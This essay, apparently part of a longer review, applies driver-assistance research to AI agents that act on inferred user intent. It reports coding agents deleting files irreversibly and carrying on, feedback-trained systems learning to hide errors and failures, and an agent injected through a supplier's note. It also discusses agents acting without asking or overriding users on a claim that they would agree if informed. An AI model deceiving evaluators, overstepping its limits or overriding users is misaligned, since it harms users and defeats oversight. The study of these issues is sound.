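Field tests have measured how drivers respond to assistance over thousands of hours of driving, but they have not tested whether a system can distinguish a driver who has missed a car from one who has seen it and decided to go ahead. Stapel and colleagues came closer to testing this in Delft by checking which road users drivers remembered after each turn, but their experiment was far smaller than the field tests.

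## Lessons for AI agents that act on inferred intent

Suppose an AI agent working on someone's computer proposes deleting an old project folder to free up space. The user remembers the folder as a set of drafts and approves, but the folder also holds the only copy of a signed contract. The approval is good evidence that the user wants the space, but poor evidence that they want to lose the contract. It reflects what the user remembered, just as steering towards an occupied lane reflects what the driver has noticed.

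Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered, 40% were unrecoverable. People are more likely to report serious losses than minor ones, so this figure doesn't show how often agents cause lasting harm. The reports help explain why asking for approval often fails to prevent such harm. An approval prompt usually shows the command the agent wants to run, not what the command will do to the user's files. The agent may not have this information either. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

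### Assistance games with partial information

An assistance game models a person and an AI who share one objective that only the person knows at the start. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which each sees only part of the situation. It is a POMDP with two decision-makers who receive separate observations. Both can change the state of the world and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences. In the folder example, the user knows how much the contract matters, and the agent may know that there is no other copy.

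An assistant with no aims of its own might be expected to show the person as much as possible. Emmons and colleagues proved that the best strategy sometimes requires the opposite. They define interference as choosing an action that gives the person less information when another action would have the same effect on the world and give more. They found three reasons for a helpful assistant to interfere:

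| Reason to interfere | Example | When the reason disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows something it can't tell the person | It removes software versions from a list because they won't work on the user's computer | The assistant can send messages freely |
| The person's ordinary choices don't reveal a preference the assistant needs to know | It makes one of two similar computers look like a different type, to see which type the user picks | Both can send messages freely |
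| The person makes worse choices when given more detail | It shows a short summary instead of the full manual | The person always picks the best option |

The manual example shows how small the advantage can be. A user must choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The manual gives the exact values, while the summary only identifies the better setting, which is worth 4 on average. Suppose the user follows the rule that Reddy and colleagues used for people's actions, which makes mistakes more likely when the options are close in value. The user then averages 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary.

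Whether an assistant misleads a user by hiding something depends on what the user knows about the assistant. A user who knows that it removes only incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. If they don't know this, they may think the missing versions don't exist. Emmons and colleagues also caution that assuming free communication is an idealisation, because real messages take time and can be misunderstood.

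### When should an agent wait for approval?

The off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models whether an assistant should let a person stop it. The assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide. If the person is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant loses nothing by waiting.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the assistant knows. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files, and the assistant has code written for either version 1.0 or 2.0 of the computer's operating system. Only the user knows which version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

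| User's system | Value of running code for 1.0 | Value of running code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so the user agrees. The average payoff over all four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

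The pair can raise its average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has code for version 2.0. An assistant whose only goal is the user's goal can therefore have a reason to act without asking the user.

A single message removes that reason. If the assistant tells the user which code it has, the user can approve the two combinations that work and refuse the others, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always wait without lowering the payoff. But in some of their games, giving the user more information or letting the assistant send a few more messages made the best assistant wait less often.

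The game has a single decision and no penalty for asking. It also assumes that the payoffs capture what the user cares about. Garber and colleagues warn that they may not, in which case the strategy with the highest payoff may be undesirable.

### Learning from people who see only part

Developers also use people's approval to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a system's behaviour, and training makes the behaviour they prefer more likely. Leon Lang and colleagues showed in 2024 that this training can go wrong when the judges see only part of what happened. In one of their examples, it rewards the system for hiding error messages.

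*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the condition for this failure. A worse behaviour can look best only if the judges' error favours it by more than its real disadvantage. Suppose an honest agent's work is worth 8 points and judges give it 8. Another agent's work is worth 6, but it hides a failure and judges give it 9. The judges' error of 3 points outweighs the real disadvantage of 2, so training favours the second agent.

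*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback according to what the person giving it believes happened. It describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed on video to be holding it, and people approved. Taken at face value, their approval teaches the robot to put its hand in front of the ball. If the system accounts for their belief that the hand was holding the ball, it can learn that they want the ball grasped.

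In their model, a judge's rating is a sum over features of the behaviour:

*rating = sum of (how strongly the judge believes a feature is present × how much the judge values it)*

A system that knows users' ratings and beliefs can work out their values only if the beliefs vary enough. If users never believe that a deletion will destroy an only copy, that possibility never affects their ratings. The system then couldn't learn from even a thousand approvals how much they would mind losing one. Lang and Forré proved when such ambiguity disappears. Their work is theoretical and leaves practical tests to later research.

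### Making the inferred goal correctable and visible

Even when a person and a robot can both see everything, the robot can interpret the person's actions in a way that makes correction impossible. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot that take turns building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. One possible shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

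Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, but the robot gives that shape only a 20% chance. The person puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that people simply work towards their shape, so it expects someone who wanted the other shape to make this move half the time. Its estimate for the correct shape rises to only 33%, or 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. Putting a block on top instead would have made the robot certain of the wrong shape, so neither move could have corrected it.

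In Lazarski and Fisac's solution, the robot assumes that people choose moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the mixed shape could have made that clear by putting a block on top, so a block at the side suggests the other shape. In their calculations, the robot becomes nearly certain of the correct shape after one move if it assumes that the person is highly rational. They haven't tested this with people.

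This solution could backfire when the person has missed something. If a system treated every action as a deliberate message, a driver steering towards a car they hadn't noticed would seem to be insisting on the lane change.

A robot can also reveal what it has inferred, so that the person can correct it early. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, studied this with a robot that helps people reach for one of two objects lying close together. The most direct movement towards one object looks much like a movement towards the other. Their system therefore gives each possible movement a score for clarity:

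*L = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | closest alternative goal)*

*L* is 0 if a movement is equally likely for both goals, and about 2.1 if it is eight times as likely for the inferred goal. The robot chooses a movement that combines clarity with progress towards the object.

In a simulation, 20 people correctly identified the robot's inferred goal 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, hardly better than guessing, and 96% and 99% of the time with the two clearer versions. Some of them found the clearest version too assertive. In a test with 15 people and a real robot arm, clear movement reduced their control effort by 27% but made the task take 12% longer.

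Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong, and they warn that assertive movement could then make its error harder to ignore. Their method also reveals only the inferred goal. An agent could clearly show that it thinks the user wants more disk space without revealing that it has overlooked the contract.

### Displaying a fact doesn't make someone aware of it

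In driving, a rule that assumed drivers were aware of whatever they looked at did worse than ignoring gaze. Software makes the equivalent mistake when it assumes that users know whatever has appeared on their screen. Researchers have tested this assumption on users' approvals of AI agents' actions.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

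Eighty volunteers each judged 12 simulated requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
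| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but people with the full log still approved almost a third of the unsafe requests. The participants were judging invented tasks, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own data.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people approved many agent actions they had not asked for. The study had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks. One group first set rules that allowed, forbade or required approval for whole categories of action, such as spending money. Across this group, the agent carried out 148 unrequested actions, 133 of them with explicit approval.

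The 133 approvals weren't necessarily mistakes. Someone may be pleased with an action they didn't request, just as a driver may accept a lane change that the car proposes. To tell mistaken approvals from informed ones, researchers would need to ask people what they understood when they approved each action.

### An approval is evidence about belief as well as goals

A user's approval, like a driver's turn of the wheel, can be evidence that the person has missed something. In an invented example, an agent asks to delete a folder in which it has found the only copy of a contract. Users who don't know the contract is there approve the deletion 95% of the time, and users who do know approve it 10% of the time.

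| What the user did first | Chance they don't know about the contract, before approval | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't open the folder | 80% | 97% |
| Opened the folder | 20% | 70% |

In both cases, the approval should make the agent more concerned that the user has overlooked the contract. An agent that treats approval only as permission would instead proceed with more confidence.

For software agents, this lesson is still mainly an analogy. The closest tests are the maze simulations by Rane and colleagues and the spacecraft game by Reddy and colleagues, in which systems inferred people's mistaken beliefs from their actions. Studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues examined how people approve actions, not whether an agent can recognise a mistaken approval.

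For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and were less sure what agents did out of view. Based on these findings, Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach. A user who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may still want it to free up space some other way.

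### Supply the missing fact before resisting

A warning works best if it tells the person something they can use. In the simulator experiment by Hesse and colleagues, drivers controlled a false swerve better after tugs on the wheel that indicated the swerve's direction than after a beep. In software, a general "Are you sure?" is like the beep. A useful message would name the contract and explain that the agent can't find another copy.

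Experiments on AI agents partly support this lesson. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, showing people the exact details, the user's limits and the full log reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with a short description. Also stating the combined effect of the agent's actions reduced them by another 8.3 points. This extra benefit is uncertain, because the statistically adjusted reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Stating the combined effect also didn't help with violations that depended on several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without it.

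The researchers also tested whether software could find and block the problems. Their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it was allowed to block actions, the share of runs in which one agent caused an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Blocking may therefore prevent more harm than informing people, although the two tests used different measures, so they can't be compared directly.

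The monitor was enforcing limits that the user had set, such as sending only summary totals. It didn't have to guess what the user would want if better informed. The folder case is harder because the user has never forbidden deleting the contract, so the agent has good reason to tell the user the fact first and let them decide. The experiments haven't compared blocking people immediately with giving them a fact before blocking them.

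The user's answer can also correct the agent. For example, the user may have another copy on a memory stick that the agent can't see. As with driver priority, the chance that the system is wrong is a reason to let the person decide.

### People adapt to the signal the system uses

Lane departure warnings led drivers to signal more, which made the indicator a better guide to intent. People who use AI agents also change their habits, but those changes don't always make their approvals more informative.

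*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, a coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Their approvals became weaker evidence that they had considered each action, and interrupting may have become a more important way for them to express disagreement. Because users chose their own settings, the data don't show that experience caused the change.

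Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. Suppose an agent asks before every deletion, and the user approves 20 in a row without reading the details, just to get through the prompts. If the agent concludes that deletions no longer need approval, it may delete a contract the user needs without asking.

Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Yan's study, people chose to be asked each time for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but this group's rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked about every action. The designs differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show that fewer prompts made people less careful. These studies document people adapting to agents, but they don't test whether using approvals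 as a signal changes what approvals mean. A test would have to vary how the agent uses approvals and follow the same people over time.

### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Software agents usually have no eye-tracking data. They can record whether a user opened a folder or how long a prompt stayed on the screen, but these are weaker evidence of what the user saw. A user may open a folder and read only the first few names, or leave a prompt open while away from the screen. Even a perfect record of what appeared on the screen, like a record of a driver's mirror checks, would not show what the person noticed.

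The possible goals are also much more varied. A driver on a motorway can choose from only a few manoeuvres, while someone who asks an agent to tidy up a project could want any of hundreds of outcomes. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) addressed part of this problem with a robot that people control remotely. One AI model lists plausible tasks from the robot's camera images, and another chooses among them using the person's control input. The system runs the second model several times and offers help only if enough of the answers agree. It then asks the person to confirm before it acts.

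In a study with 13 people, CASPER completed 88.9% of tasks, compared with 76.4% when people controlled the robot alone and at most 45.0% with two simpler kinds of assistance. This shows that a system can infer goals from a fairly open list. However, several answers can agree and still be wrong, because they may all rely on the same incomplete information. Confirmation also covers only the person's goal, not what they know, so someone may correctly confirm that they want a folder deleted without knowing what is in it.

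An agent usually has more time to ask than a car does in an emergency. People judging agents' requests took a median of 16 to 39 seconds, and a deletion can often wait until the next day. But too many questions would try the user's patience, so an agent should ask only about facts that could change the decision.

Software can also make some actions reversible, whereas a car can't undo a collision. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. The file system protects the contract only if the user notices that it is missing before accepting the changes, and it can't undo a password leak.

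### When "you would agree if you knew" becomes an excuse

Informed intent is easiest to defend in the blind-spot case because the relevant fact is specific, the driver can check it within seconds, and almost nobody wants a collision. An AI agent may deal with facts that are harder to check and choices on which reasonable people differ. For example, it could refuse to send a user's angry resignation letter because it predicts the user would regret it, and describe the refusal as serving what the user really wants.

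An agent's claim that the user would change their mind if they knew certain facts is hard to disprove if the agent never tells them those facts. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes the problem worse, because a person's behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and errors. If the agent can treat every disagreement as ignorance, it can attribute almost any preference to the user.

Emmons and colleagues' simulations show how this could happen even with an assistant that shares the user's aims. The assistant could hide some of five products before a simulated person chose one. When the person chose almost at random, the best strategy was to hide all but one. This helped the person in the model, where the assistant's estimate of their rationality was correct. A real agent that underestimated its user's rationality could take away choices the user was able to make.

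An agent can reduce this danger by using informed intent only as a reason to pause and tell the user a specific fact. Once the user knows that the folder contains the only copy of the contract, their answer replaces the agent's prediction. If they still want to delete it, the agent can no longer justify refusing by claiming that they would agree if they knew, though it may have another reason to refuse, such as harm to someone else or a rule the user set earlier.
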